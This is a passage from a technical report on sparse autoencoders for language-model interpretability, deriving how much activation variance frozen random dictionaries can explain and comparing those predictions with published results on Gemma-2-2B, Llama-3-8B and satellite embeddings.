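The formula agrees with a known result for blind selection. If the encoder picked k atoms without using the activation, A would be k/d and the formula would give an EV of exactly k/d. In *Sparse approximation based on a random overcomplete basis*, Nakanishi-Ohno, Obuchi and colleagues (2015) derive the corresponding relative error, 1 − k/d, for blind selection on Gaussian data.

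The table gives the predictions for three sizes. The first is that of the Gemma-2-2B dictionary, the second uses the activation dimension of many larger open models, and the third is small enough for synthetic tests. All the figures were calculated for this report.

| d | m | k | A | EV, common scaling | EV, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 160 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
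| 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

All three dictionaries have 32 atoms per dimension, so the differences come almost entirely from k/d, which is 0.07, 0.04 and 0.20. The approximations are coarser in 100 dimensions, where the predictions could be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

The predicted EV depends much more on the number of active atoms than on the size of the dictionary. With the Gemma-sized dictionary and common scaling, it is 0.28 at k = 80 and 0.55 at k = 320. Doubling the number of atoms while keeping k at 160 raises it only from 0.41 to 0.44, because the cutoff t rises slowly as the selected fraction of atoms shrinks. Allowing negative coefficients has the same effect as doubling the dictionary, because each atom can then also be used in the opposite direction. Even a dictionary with one atom per dimension would reach 0.21, three times the 0.07 from choosing atoms without regard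 to the vector.

The 0.43 in the first row is below the 0.58 that Korznikov and colleagues measured with a frozen random decoder. Choosing the atoms more carefully would provide part of the possible gain.

### Choosing atoms one after another

An encoder that scores every atom once can select atoms that point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 0), the encoder can keep two atoms, and the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0.96, 0, 0.28) and (0, 1, 0). Their scores are 2, 1.92 and 1, so the encoder keeps the first two. The best reconstruction from those two atoms is (2, 0, 0), which misses the second coordinate and has a squared error of 1, or 20% of the activation's squared length.

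If we now choose the atoms one at a time, the first choice is again (1, 0, 0), with coefficient 2. Subtracting its contribution leaves a residual of (0, 1, 0). The second atom scores 0 against this residual and the third scores 1, so we choose the third, and the reconstruction is exact.

This procedure is matching pursuit. Goyal (1998) describes it as a greedy successive approximation over an overcomplete set, and engineers had by then applied it to image and video coding. At each step it finds the atom with the largest inner product with the current residual, subtracts its contribution, and scores the atoms again against the new residual. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares after each step.

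Near-duplicates are rare among random atoms in thousands of dimensions, but scoring the atoms only once still causes a similar problem. Each selected atom adds a component perpendicular to the activation. In the Gemma-sized example with common scaling, the remaining error is 0.59, of which 0.24 comes from the accumulated perpendicular components. A greedy method includes these components in the residual, so later atoms can correct them.

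Greedy reductions in error also compound. An atom whose cosine with the residual is z leaves 1 − z² of the squared error, so the fraction left after k steps is the product of k such factors. If the squared cosines add up to A, this product is about e^(−A), which is always smaller than the 1/(1 + A) left by scoring the atoms only once. For A = 0.69, the two fractions are 0.50 and 0.59.

Greedy selection doesn't get quite the same A, however, because the residual depends on the atoms already chosen. The remaining scores are therefore no longer exactly independent normal draws. Venkataramanan and colleagues avoid this by dividing the dictionary into sections and choosing one atom from each. When the encoder reaches a section, the residual depends only on the signal and earlier sections, so the new atoms are independent of it and the lemma about normal scores applies exactly.

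The Gemma-sized dictionary would have 160 sections of about 461 atoms each. The largest of 461 standard normal draws has a mean square of about 9.2, so each step removes 9.2/2,304, or 0.4%, of the remaining squared error. After 160 steps, 0.53 of the squared error remains, so the EV is 0.47. The same calculation gives an EV of 0.33 for the second row of the table and 0.78 for the third. All three beat scoring once, even with least-squares coefficients, although each step considers only a small part of the dictionary. Searching the whole dictionary at every step should do better, but the independence argument no longer applies.

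Venkataramanan and colleagues designed a compression method they call a sparse regression code. The encoder and decoder both know the coefficients in advance, so the encoder stores only which atom it chose from each section. They show that as the signal gets longer, the error approaches the minimum possible for Gaussian data with the same amount of storage. The encoder achieves the same error on any ergodic source (a random signal whose long-run averages converge to fixed values) with the same variance. With a random dictionary, it therefore approximates structured data as accurately as Gaussian noise, but it doesn't use the structure to reduce the error further.

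Jeong and Kim prove a related result for dictionaries without sections. For a suitable dictionary whose size grows exponentially with d, repeatedly choosing the best single atom for the residual gives an error of at most about m^(−2k/d), and no dictionary of that size can do substantially better. They present this as a theoretical justification for matching pursuit, with the caveats that the dictionary must be exponentially large and must represent every signal uniformly well with a single atom.

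SAE dictionaries are far too small for that regime. For one atom to explain half the variance of an arbitrary vector in 2,304 dimensions, the dictionary would need about 2¹¹⁵², or 10³⁴⁷, atoms. If we apply the formula to 73,728 atoms anyway, it gives an EV of 0.79 at k = 160, which is higher than any dictionary of this size can reach on data without preferred directions.

Nakanishi-Ohno and colleagues compared methods for selecting vectors from random dictionaries. They used statistical physics to calculate how well exhaustive search and L1 regularisation would do on very large problems, and checked the calculations numerically on smaller ones. Exhaustive search did far better than L1. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a practical algorithm, also did much better than an exact L1 solution, but not as well as exhaustive search.

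The success of L1 minimisation in compressed sensing doesn't carry over here, because there is no exact sparse code to find. In Nakanishi-Ohno and colleagues' analysis, both exhaustive search and L1 minimisation can make the error as small as desired at a fixed k/d, given a large enough random dictionary. But as the target error shrinks, the required dictionary size grows polynomially for exhaustive search and exponentially for L1.

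### A ceiling for data with no preferred direction

Better selection can only go so far. Fletcher and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error for Gaussian signals with equal variance in every direction. The limit applies to every dictionary of a given size, designed or random, and to every way of choosing the atoms. Let J be the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. The mean squared error, as a share of the variance, is then at least

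(1 − k/d) × (k/d)^(k/(d−k)) × J^(−2/(d−k))

EV cannot exceed one minus this quantity. This limit is 0.74 for the Gemma-sized dictionary, 0.55 for the dictionary in 4,096 dimensions and 0.97 for the one in 100 dimensions.

The proof treats sparse approximation as a compression scheme. Storing a reconstruction requires recording the set of atoms it uses, which takes at most log₂ J bits, and the rounded coefficients. Information theory gives the least error that any scheme can achieve on Gaussian data with a given number of bits. If sparse approximation were too accurate, this scheme would beat that limit. For the Gemma-sized dictionary, specifying 160 atoms out of 73,728 takes about 1,641 bits, or 0.71 bits per dimension. On Gaussian data, that would be enough for an EV of about 0.63, even without the information in the coefficients.

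Jeong and Kim restate the bound only in the limit as the signal's dimension goes to infinity, but the original proof by Fletcher and colleagues covers Gaussian signals at any d, m and k. For signals with mean zero, a slightly tighter form in their appendix lowers the first two ceilings by about 0.01.

A counting argument from Mulayoff and Michaeli gives nearly the same answer. Any set of k atoms spans a subspace, and every such subspace has the same chance of capturing a given share of a randomly oriented vector. Multiplying that chance by the number of sets gives an upper limit on the chance that any set succeeds. For the Gemma-sized dictionary, this limit falls below one at an EV of about 0.73. At 0.75 it is below 10⁻³⁵, so hardly any randomly oriented vector could be approximated that well.

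To test how close random dictionaries come to the best possible one, Fletcher and colleagues compared random atoms with atoms spaced as far apart as possible, in 4, 6 and 10 dimensions with one or two active atoms. They found little difference in the approximation error, and both dictionaries followed the trend of the bound. These problems are tiny because finding the best set of atoms by exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical.

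*The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (Venkataramanan and Tatikonda, 2014) shows that, for large problems, the best sparse regression code reaches the Gaussian rate-distortion limit, the smallest error possible for Gaussian data at a given number of bits. These codes keep the random Gaussian dictionary and the rule of one atom per section, and give all the active atoms the same fixed coefficient. Earlier work had proved the result only for errors below about 20% of the variance, while this paper covers all error levels. The dictionary only has to grow as a power of d, whereas a classical random codebook grows exponentially. Finding the best code is not practical, so the theorem serves as a benchmark for faster encoders.

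With k sections of m/k atoms, the limiting error is

e^(−2k ln(m/k)/d)

For the Gemma-sized dictionary this gives an EV of 0.57, which is below the ceiling of 0.74 because the code must take one atom from each section and can't adjust its coefficients. The 0.57 is also a limit for very large problems, and the theorem requires sections much larger than 461 atoms. The greedy calculation for 461-atom sections gave 0.47. Venkataramanan and colleagues note that their greedy encoder's error approaches its limit slowly, with a gap that shrinks roughly like log log d / log d.

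The RIP condition compares k ln(m/k) with d. Recovery is easier when k ln(m/k) is small relative to d, because there are then few enough sparse codes for their signals to stay apart. Approximation error falls as k ln(m/k) grows, because more codes leave fewer gaps between their signals. At k = 160, the Gemma-sized dictionary is too large for the RIP guarantee, but its size lets it capture a substantial share of any vector.

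Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that data with no preferred direction is the hardest case for a designed dictionary. On any other distribution, the best possible dictionary is at least as likely to meet a given error target. If activations favour some directions, a dictionary fitted to them can exceed the ceiling for directionless data. The trained SAE scored 0.85 on Gemma-2-2B, which would be impossible at k = 160 if the activations had no structure. The directions of isotropic random atoms can't reflect this structure because they are drawn without using the data.

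### How many atoms would make every vector sparse?

We can also fix the error in advance and ask how large the dictionary must be. Mulayoff and Michaeli call a dictionary universal if every vector has a k-sparse approximation within a given relative error. This question is about the number of columns, whereas in compressed sensing we ask how few rows a matrix needs.

Their main result is that the required number of atoms per dimension grows like

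m/d ≈ (1/ε)^(d/k − 1)

ε is the length of the error divided by the length of the vector, so an EV of 0.90 corresponds to ε² = 0.10, or ε ≈ 0.32. The law omits slower-growing factors that the full bounds include.

The exponent depends on d/k, so the required size is extremely sensitive to sparsity. At d = 2,304 and k = 160 the exponent is 13.4. For an EV of 0.90 on structureless data, the lower bound then requires about 22,000 atoms per dimension, or some 50 million atoms. Doubling k to 320 reduces the exponent to 6.2 and the lower bound to about 16 atoms per dimension, which is fewer than the 32 that the Gemma-sized dictionary has. (The lower bound doesn't show that 16 would be enough.)

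Mulayoff and Michaeli obtain their upper bounds from a deliberately simple dictionary. They divide the d coordinates into k blocks, give each block its own atoms and choose one atom per block. Atoms in different blocks are exactly perpendicular, so they don't interfere and the best atom in each block can be found separately. With 32 atoms per dimension, k/d at the Gemma value and coefficients of either sign, their average-case result implies that this dictionary, chosen without any knowledge of the data, can explain about half the variance in very large problems (an EV of about 0.51). This figure is an interpolation, because the theorem assumes that d/k is a whole number and here it is 14.4.

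They also ran orthogonal matching pursuit on Gaussian vectors with full Gaussian dictionaries, using k/d = 0.2 and a target EV of 0.90. The law gives 100 atoms per dimension here, while the sharper average-case bounds put the requirement between about 2 and 54. At d = 1,600, the success rate rose steeply from near zero to near one as the dictionary grew past a critical size between the bounds. At d = 100 and k = 20, the full Gaussian dictionary needed moderately fewer atoms than the block version.

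Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that universal sparse representation is practical only at moderate sparsity, with k/d around 0.3 as their example. For smaller k/d, a high score on every possible vector would require an impractically large dictionary, but a lower score would not. At k/d = 0.07, the random dictionary of 73,728 atoms reaches 0.41 with only one round of scoring.

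## How well do sparse autoencoders with frozen random decoders reconstruct real activations?

Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen decoders with isotropic atoms explained between 27% and 46% of the variance of language-model activations. These results are within 5 percentage points of the predictions for an untrained encoder, which are 41% for Gemma-2-2B and 30% for a model with 4,096 dimensions. The 58% that they highlight for a frozen decoder comes from covariance-matched atoms, which the prediction doesn't cover. Fully trained SAEs explained 81% to 89%.

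### Scores on three layers of two language models

Korznikov and colleagues took activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model takes as input and adds to. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. All the dictionaries have 32 atoms per dimension.

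Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, at an L0 of 80, 115, 160, 225 or 320. One run took about 12 hours on a single GPU. The scores below are averages over three random seeds at an L0 of 160.

All the SAEs in a comparison had the same initial weights, data order and training settings. The fully trained SAE also started from isotropic random atoms, so the gap between it and the SAE with the isotropic frozen decoder shows how much training the atoms improves reconstruction. These shared settings may understate how well frozen decoders can reconstruct activations, because settings that suit an ordinary SAE may not suit one with fixed atoms.

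| Activations | SAE type | Fully trained | Frozen decoder, isotropic | Frozen decoder, covariance-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.852 | 0.430 | 0.570 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 0.852 | 0.457 | 0.578 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 0.887 | 0.404 | 0.555 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 0.887 | 0.432 | 0.543 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 0.805 | 0.268 | 0.426 |
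| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 0.805 | 0.291 | 0.000 |

The differences look larger when measured by unexplained variance. Among the BatchTopK SAEs, covariance-matched decoders leave about three to four times as much variance unexplained as trained ones, and isotropic decoders about four to five times as much. In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues write that random baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability, probing and editing. In the body of the paper, they also describe the frozen SAEs' EV as comparable and say that some match trained SAEs. The scores in the table don't support this for strictly frozen decoders. The match Korznikov and colleagues report is between a fully trained ReLU SAE and a variant whose atoms can move slightly during training.

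They also compared the trained SAE with five frozen variants of each SAE type on each of the three layers, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both sets of scores vary equally. The trained SAE had a significantly higher EV in all 30 comparisons. With only three seeds, the test could easily miss a small difference, but the smallest gap here is 0.06, and most scores vary by only a few thousandths between seeds.

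One of the 30 comparisons is with a failed run. The JumpReLU SAE with covariance-matched atoms on Llama scored 0.000 on every seed, the same as returning the average activation every time. Classifying text from its code was 0.500 accurate, the same as guessing. Most likely, every latent switched off and only the decoder's constant offset remained. This can happen with JumpReLU because it learns its thresholds, while BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of scores per batch during training. The atoms weren't the cause, since BatchTopK reached 0.426 with atoms drawn in the same way.

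EV doesn't depend on which directions the language model uses. To measure the effect on the model itself, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the activations with their reconstructions and ran the remaining layers. They recorded the cross-entropy, which rises as next-token prediction gets worse, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones. They describe the degradation with frozen decoders as modest compared with trained SAEs. In their chart captions, they write that the frozen baselines match trained SAEs, but this is again accurate only for the variant whose atoms can move. If the degradation is modest, much of the variance that random atoms miss has little effect on next-token prediction.

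### The isotropic scores are close to the predictions

The predictions are for an encoder that scores every atom once and sets the coefficients either with a common scaling or by least squares. Neither version uses information about language models, and neither was fitted to these results.

| Activations | Predicted, common scaling | Predicted, least squares | Measured, BatchTopK | Measured, JumpReLU |
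|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.430 | 0.457 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.404 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.268 | 0.291 |

The formula correctly puts Llama well below Gemma, because 160 active atoms are a smaller share of Llama's dimensions.

The formula also gives the two Gemma layers the same score, because d, m and k are the same for both. The measured scores differ by about 0.025, with layer 19 lower. Trained SAEs instead score higher on layer 19 (0.887) than on layer 12 (0.852). Whatever makes layer 19 easier for a trained dictionary doesn't help isotropic atoms, as expected, since their directions are drawn independently of the data.

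However, some of the agreement may be luck, because Korznikov and colleagues trained their encoders and the prediction is for an untrained one. The untrained encoder's rows are the atoms multiplied by a common factor. Training could have found these same rows, so a well-trained encoder should do at least as well. It could also do better by correcting for overlaps between atoms or by learning which activations are common. For instance, choosing atoms one after another would give about 0.47 on Gemma and 0.33 on Llama. None of the isotropic decoders reached these values, and on Llama both fell slightly short of the prediction for an untrained encoder.

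Something must therefore have lowered the scores too. Dead latents, which never switch on, are one possibility because they make the dictionary effectively smaller. If half of Llama's atoms were dead, the predicted EV would fall from 0.30 to 0.28. (This figure and the others below for which no paper is named are calculated here.)

Centring could also matter. The prediction assumes that the decoder's constant offset supplies the average activation, so the atoms reconstruct only the deviations from it. If the atoms also had to reconstruct the average, and its squared length were a tenth of the variance, the predicted error for Gemma would grow from 0.59 to 0.65 of the variance, and the EV would fall from 0.41 to 0.35.

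Unequal activation lengths raise the overall EV. In a BatchTopK SAE, longer activations get more atoms because their scores are higher. Suppose half the activations were twice as long as the others. With an untrained encoder on Gemma, the long ones would get about 320 atoms each and the short ones almost none. The long activations would have an EV of 0.55 and account for four fifths of the variance, so the overall EV would be 0.44 instead of 0.41, even though the short ones would have no reconstruction beyond the average.

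Each of these effects is about as large as the differences between the predicted and measured scores, and some of them may cancel. The agreement supports the explanation that many slightly aligned atoms add up to a fair approximation, but it doesn't show that the formula is accurate to within 0.02.

Varying L0 would be a stronger test of the formula. For isotropic atoms on Gemma, it predicts an EV of 0.28 at an L0 of 80 and 0.55 at 320. Korznikov and colleagues trained frozen decoders over this range, but their main charts show the covariance-matched version, to which the formula doesn't apply.

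### A test on satellite data

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* gives two more scores to compare with the formula, at much smaller sizes. Each embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise a year of satellite observations of one ten-metre square of land. Google's AlphaEarth model uses 64 numbers per square, and another model, Tessera, uses 128. For each model, the researchers trained a BatchTopK SAE with 1,024 frozen random atoms and an average of 16 active.

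| Embedding | d | Predicted, common scaling | Predicted, least squares | Measured, frozen decoder | Measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Tessera | 128 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The formula again ranks the two data sets correctly, but the measured scores exceed the predictions by 0.16 and 0.10 with common scaling. The encoder in these experiments started with the atoms as its rows, so apart from scaling it matched the untrained encoder assumed in the prediction. Much of the excess must therefore have come from training the encoder.

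Training has more to correct here than on the language models. AlphaEarth has only 64 dimensions, so the 16 selected atoms overlap heavily. In the calculation with common scaling, these overlaps cause about 62% of the remaining error on AlphaEarth, compared with 41% on Gemma. Choosing one atom at a time from 16 groups of 64, and correcting for earlier choices at each step, would give an EV of about 0.77 on AlphaEarth and 0.51 on Tessera. The trained encoders did slightly better, even though they compute the whole code in one pass. The calculation ignores any structure in the data, which the encoders could learn to use.

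The embeddings have usable structure. The first 16 principal components of AlphaEarth explain 0.70 of its variance, whereas 16 of 64 dimensions would explain 0.25 if the variance were equal in all directions. For Tessera, the figures are 0.52 and 0.125.

The random dictionary beat the principal components on AlphaEarth (0.78 to 0.70) and roughly matched them on Tessera (0.54 to 0.52). Principal components are the best fixed set of 16 directions for squared error. The random atoms are individually much worse, but the encoder can pick a different 16 for each square of land. On AlphaEarth, being able to choose improves reconstruction more than fitting the directions to the data does.

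### Trained dictionaries use structure in the data

On all three layers, the trained SAEs scored above the ceiling that Fletcher and colleagues' theorem implies for data without structure. They scored 0.852 and 0.887 on the two Gemma layers, where the ceiling is 0.74, and 0.805 on the Llama layer, where it is 0.55.

The theorem assumes Gaussian data and the same number of active atoms for every activation. A BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE can use more atoms on activations with larger norms, which in principle lets it exceed the ceiling on data that has no preferred directions but varies in norm. This is unlikely to explain the trained SAEs' scores, because the isotropic frozen decoders could also vary the number of atoms, and they scored close to a prediction that ignores this variation. The excess over the ceiling on Llama is also very large, at 0.25.

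The Tessera result supports the same conclusion, since the trained EV of 0.92 exceeds the ceiling of 0.84. On AlphaEarth the ceiling is 0.98, because a quarter as many active atoms as dimensions is enough to approximate almost any vector. The trained SAE's EV of 0.97 is below that ceiling, so even data without structure could reach that score.

Covariance-matched decoders on the language models also score below the ceilings. A good enough search could therefore reach the same scores on directionless data, so only the comparison with isotropic atoms shows that matching the covariance helps. Excluding the failed run, covariance matching raised the scores by 0.11 to 0.16.

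A few directions with unusually high variance would let a trained dictionary exceed the ceiling, so the structure it uses need not be the features that researchers are looking for.

### Random encoders with trained decoders

Korznikov and colleagues also tried the reverse, fixing the encoder's rows at random directions and training the decoder. Each latent then responds to a direction unrelated to the data, but training can adjust what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

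| Activations | SAE type | Frozen encoder, isotropic | Frozen encoder, covariance-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.475 | 0.112 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 0.609 | −0.017 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 0.562 | 0.523 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 0.590 | 0.512 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 0.424 | 0.408 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 0.473 | 0.414 |

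Using a fixed random encoder with a trained decoder is closer to compressed sensing than freezing the decoder is, because the random directions are used to measure the activation, as they are in a scanner. Each score is the inner product of the activation with a fixed random direction, and the trained decoder contains what is known about the data.

The parallel is limited, because compressed sensing takes fewer measurements than the signal has dimensions and recovers the signal by optimisation, whereas a frozen encoder for Gemma computes 73,728 scores from an activation of 2,304 numbers. Least squares could recover the activation exactly from all the scores, without assuming sparsity. The SAE loses information only when it discards all but about 160 scores, and the decoder then reconstructs the activation from those with a single matrix multiplication.

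On data with no preferred direction, a frozen isotropic encoder should do about as well as a frozen isotropic decoder. The only direction such data would single out for a latent's atom is the latent's own encoder row, so the best decoder would copy the encoder rows, up to a common factor. This would give the untrained SAE of the earlier prediction, with an EV of 0.41 on Gemma and 0.30 on Llama.

All six scores with isotropic encoders are above these values, by 0.06 to 0.20. Here the detectors are random and never change, but the decoder can adapt its atoms to the data. If the activations were Gaussian, the best atom for a latent used alone would be its encoder row multiplied by the covariance matrix, which tilts the atom towards directions in which activations vary a lot.

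Covariance matching, which helps frozen decoders, lowered the frozen encoder's score in every row of the table. One possible reason is that covariance-matched rows cluster around the directions of greatest variance. The rows that respond most strongly to an activation may then measure nearly the same thing, leaving little information about the other directions. This doesn't explain why the drop is severe on layer 12 of Gemma but slight on Llama. Korznikov and colleagues used isotropic rows for the frozen encoders in their main results. There, the JumpReLU version on layer 12 scored slightly higher than a covariance-matched frozen decoder (0.609 against 0.578).

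### Other comparisons with randomness

All the language-model scores above come from one research group, although it also found a similar pattern with a third type of SAE, TopK, on layer 12 of Gemma. The satellite experiments are independent of that group, but they use a different kind of data with far fewer dimensions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also points out that earlier work on sparse coding had already found that random dictionaries perform well when only the encoder is trained.

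*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. It reports results for ordinary SAEs trained on Pythia language models whose weights had been randomised. In many settings, the reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models. An SAE that beats random atoms therefore shows that the activations have structure a dictionary can fit, but an untrained language model can also produce such structure.

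Random dictionaries can also provide a baseline for comparing two trained dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* measured how similar the atoms were in SAEs trained from different random seeds. With limited training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity was still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries. Two SAEs can therefore appear equally converged by reconstruction error even though their atoms have almost nothing in common.

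## How much do the encoder, the shape of the data and small decoder changes add?

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the BatchTopK SAE reached an EV of 0.430 with frozen isotropic atoms and 0.852 when fully trained. Drawing the random atoms from the covariance of the activations closes a third of that gap. Letting each atom turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction closes 84% of the gap.

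A better encoder should also help, but how much is less certain. For isotropic atoms, choosing atoms one at a time instead of scoring them all once raises the calculated EV from 0.41 to about 0.47, and no selection method could get much above 0.74.

### Why a one-pass encoder cannot recover every code

An SAE's encoder is optimised once, during training, and the same encoder then computes the codes for every activation. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between these codes and the ones that a separate optimisation for each activation would find.

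O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap cannot be zero, even where compressed sensing guarantees that the codes are recoverable. The argument is short if we consider only non-negative codes. Write fᵢ for the direction of feature i and eᵢ for the encoder row that should detect it. When feature i is active alone at strength 1, the encoder should return 1 for it, so

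eᵢ · fᵢ = 1

When feature j is also active at strength 1, the correct value for feature i is still 1, so

eᵢ · fᵢ + eᵢ · fⱼ = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves eᵢ · fⱼ = 0, so each encoder row must be perpendicular to every feature direction except its own. The m × m table of all these products then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is m. But the encoder computes every score from an activation of only d numbers, which limits the rank to d. The encoder therefore can't meet this condition when there are more features than dimensions.

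In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, for example, an encoder whose rows are the atoms gives a feature a score of 1 when it is active alone and 1.31 when a neighbour is also active. A bias can't correct this, because it shifts both scores by the same amount. TopK and JumpReLU can't either, because they don't change the scores they keep.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code and doesn't give the size of the gap. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier results in which one-pass encoders recover most codes with high probability if the codes come from a suitable random distribution and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The theorem also doesn't cover encoders that have several layers or refine their estimate repeatedly.

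The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a frozen random decoder, because there is no true code to recover. But a one-pass encoder still can't fully correct for overlaps between the atoms it selects.

### How much better encoders gained in experiments

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. They scored each method by the correlation between true and estimated feature strengths. In the test most like a frozen decoder, they fixed the dictionary at the true feature directions and trained only the encoder. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary SAE encoder. Optimising the SAE's code further for each input scored highest.

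When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, per-input optimisation beat the others by more than 10%, although this advantage shrank when some features were much more common than others. In a larger test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the researchers gave the encoders the true codes to learn from. A hidden layer helped slightly more in this test than in the small problem.

The gain in reconstruction was smaller on a language model. The team trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The ordinary SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.061 with about 36 active atoms. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder lowered the error by a tenth, to 0.055, with only about 31 active atoms. Per-input optimisation had a higher error, 0.070, but it used only about 19 atoms above a small threshold, so the comparison isn't at equal sparsity. All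 of these dictionaries could adapt to their encoders, which may explain why the encoder made less difference.

In the GPT-2 experiment, latents from the encoder with a hidden layer scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than those from the ordinary SAE, with a median of 0.83 against about 0.6. In this test, one language model described each latent and another used the description to predict when it would activate. One argument for keeping encoders simple is that a more powerful one might extract information that the network itself could not, so one might expect its latents to be harder to interpret. The scores are evidence against the idea that a stronger encoder must make latents less interpretable, though they don't show that the network uses those latents.

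### Random and sampled dictionaries before language models

More than a decade earlier, Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, asked whether sparse coding succeeded in image recognition because of its learned dictionaries or because of its encoder, the method it used to compute codes. They built dictionaries of 1,600 atoms for small colour patches of 108 numbers each, paired every dictionary with every encoder, and trained a linear classifier on the codes.

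The table gives cross-validated classification accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each combination uses its best settings.

| Dictionary | One atom | Matching pursuit, ten atoms | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 65.8 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Randomly sampled patches | 70.1 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Learned by sparse coding | 70.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
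| Learned by matching pursuit, ten atoms | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

With sparse coding as the encoder, random directions came within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of the best learned dictionary in the table, and sampled patches came within 2.4 points. Changing the encoder could matter more than changing the dictionary. For the dictionary learned by sparse coding, using a full sparse code instead of one active atom raised accuracy by 7.7 points. On NORB, a second image dataset, random directions with a sparse coding encoder reached 93.8%, compared with 94.1% for a dictionary learned by sparse coding and 95.0% for sampled patches.

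The soft threshold is the encoder most like an SAE's. It takes the inner product of the input with each atom, subtracts a fixed amount and sets negative results to zero. This is a ReLU encoder whose weight rows are the atoms and whose biases are all equal, and it needs no training beyond choosing the threshold. Coates and Ng also applied it to each atom's opposite to allow for negative coefficients. The soft threshold matched or beat sparse coding on every dictionary in the table except the random one, where it was 0.8 points behind. On NORB it was slightly worse than sparse coding, but took one hour to run, while sparse coding took more than seven.

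These accuracies are compatible with the amortisation gap because a classifier needs codes that differ between a cat and a truck, and codes with many wrong coefficients can still differ in that way. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how closely random atoms reconstruct a patch.

Coates and Ng also whitened their patches, rescaling the data to vary equally in every direction. On whitened data, isotropic and covariance-matched atoms are the same. The gain from replacing random directions with sampled patches, 2.6 points with sparse coding and 4.9 with the soft threshold, must therefore come from regularities in images that a covariance doesn't capture.

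Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) later tried sampled dictionaries on language models in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. They replaced the SAE's decoder with a dictionary whose atoms are activations that the model produced on particular tokens, and its encoder with matching pursuit. The dictionary starts with the most common activations. The method then reconstructs each new activation from the atoms collected so far and adds it to the dictionary if the squared error is above a threshold. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error.

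Building such a dictionary takes about a million tokens and 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, so Leask and colleagues could build them for Llama-3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. On two Pythia models, replacing activations with reconstructions from these dictionaries harmed the model's predictions about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. On Gemma-2, the harm was substantially greater.

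These atoms aren't trained by gradient descent, but they are far from random. Each is a real activation, added to the dictionary because the existing atoms represented it badly. The results on Pythia show that a dictionary can approach an SAE's performance without learned directions, but not how much of this is due to matching pursuit and how much to the choice of atoms.

### Why covariance-matched atoms waste less

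A language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Isotropic atoms are, on average, as large in the directions where the activations hardly vary as in the directions where they vary most.

Take an invented example in two dimensions. The activations are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so 90% of the variance lies along the first axis. Suppose we draw the atom (0.6, 0.8) and allow coefficients of either sign. It captures 0.6² = 36% of the squared length of the first two activations and 64% of that of the other two. Weighted by variance, this comes to

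0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.39

To match the covariance, we stretch the atom in the same proportions as the data. Activations are three times as spread out along the first axis, so (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.8, 0.8), or (0.91, 0.41) after rescaling to length one. The new atom captures 84% of the squared length along the first axis and 16% along the second:

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.77

The atom now does worse on the short activations, but these contribute little to the variance. Averaged over all random draws, a single isotropic atom captures 50% of the variance in this example and a covariance-matched atom captures 70%. (These figures, and those below for which no paper is named, are calculated here.)

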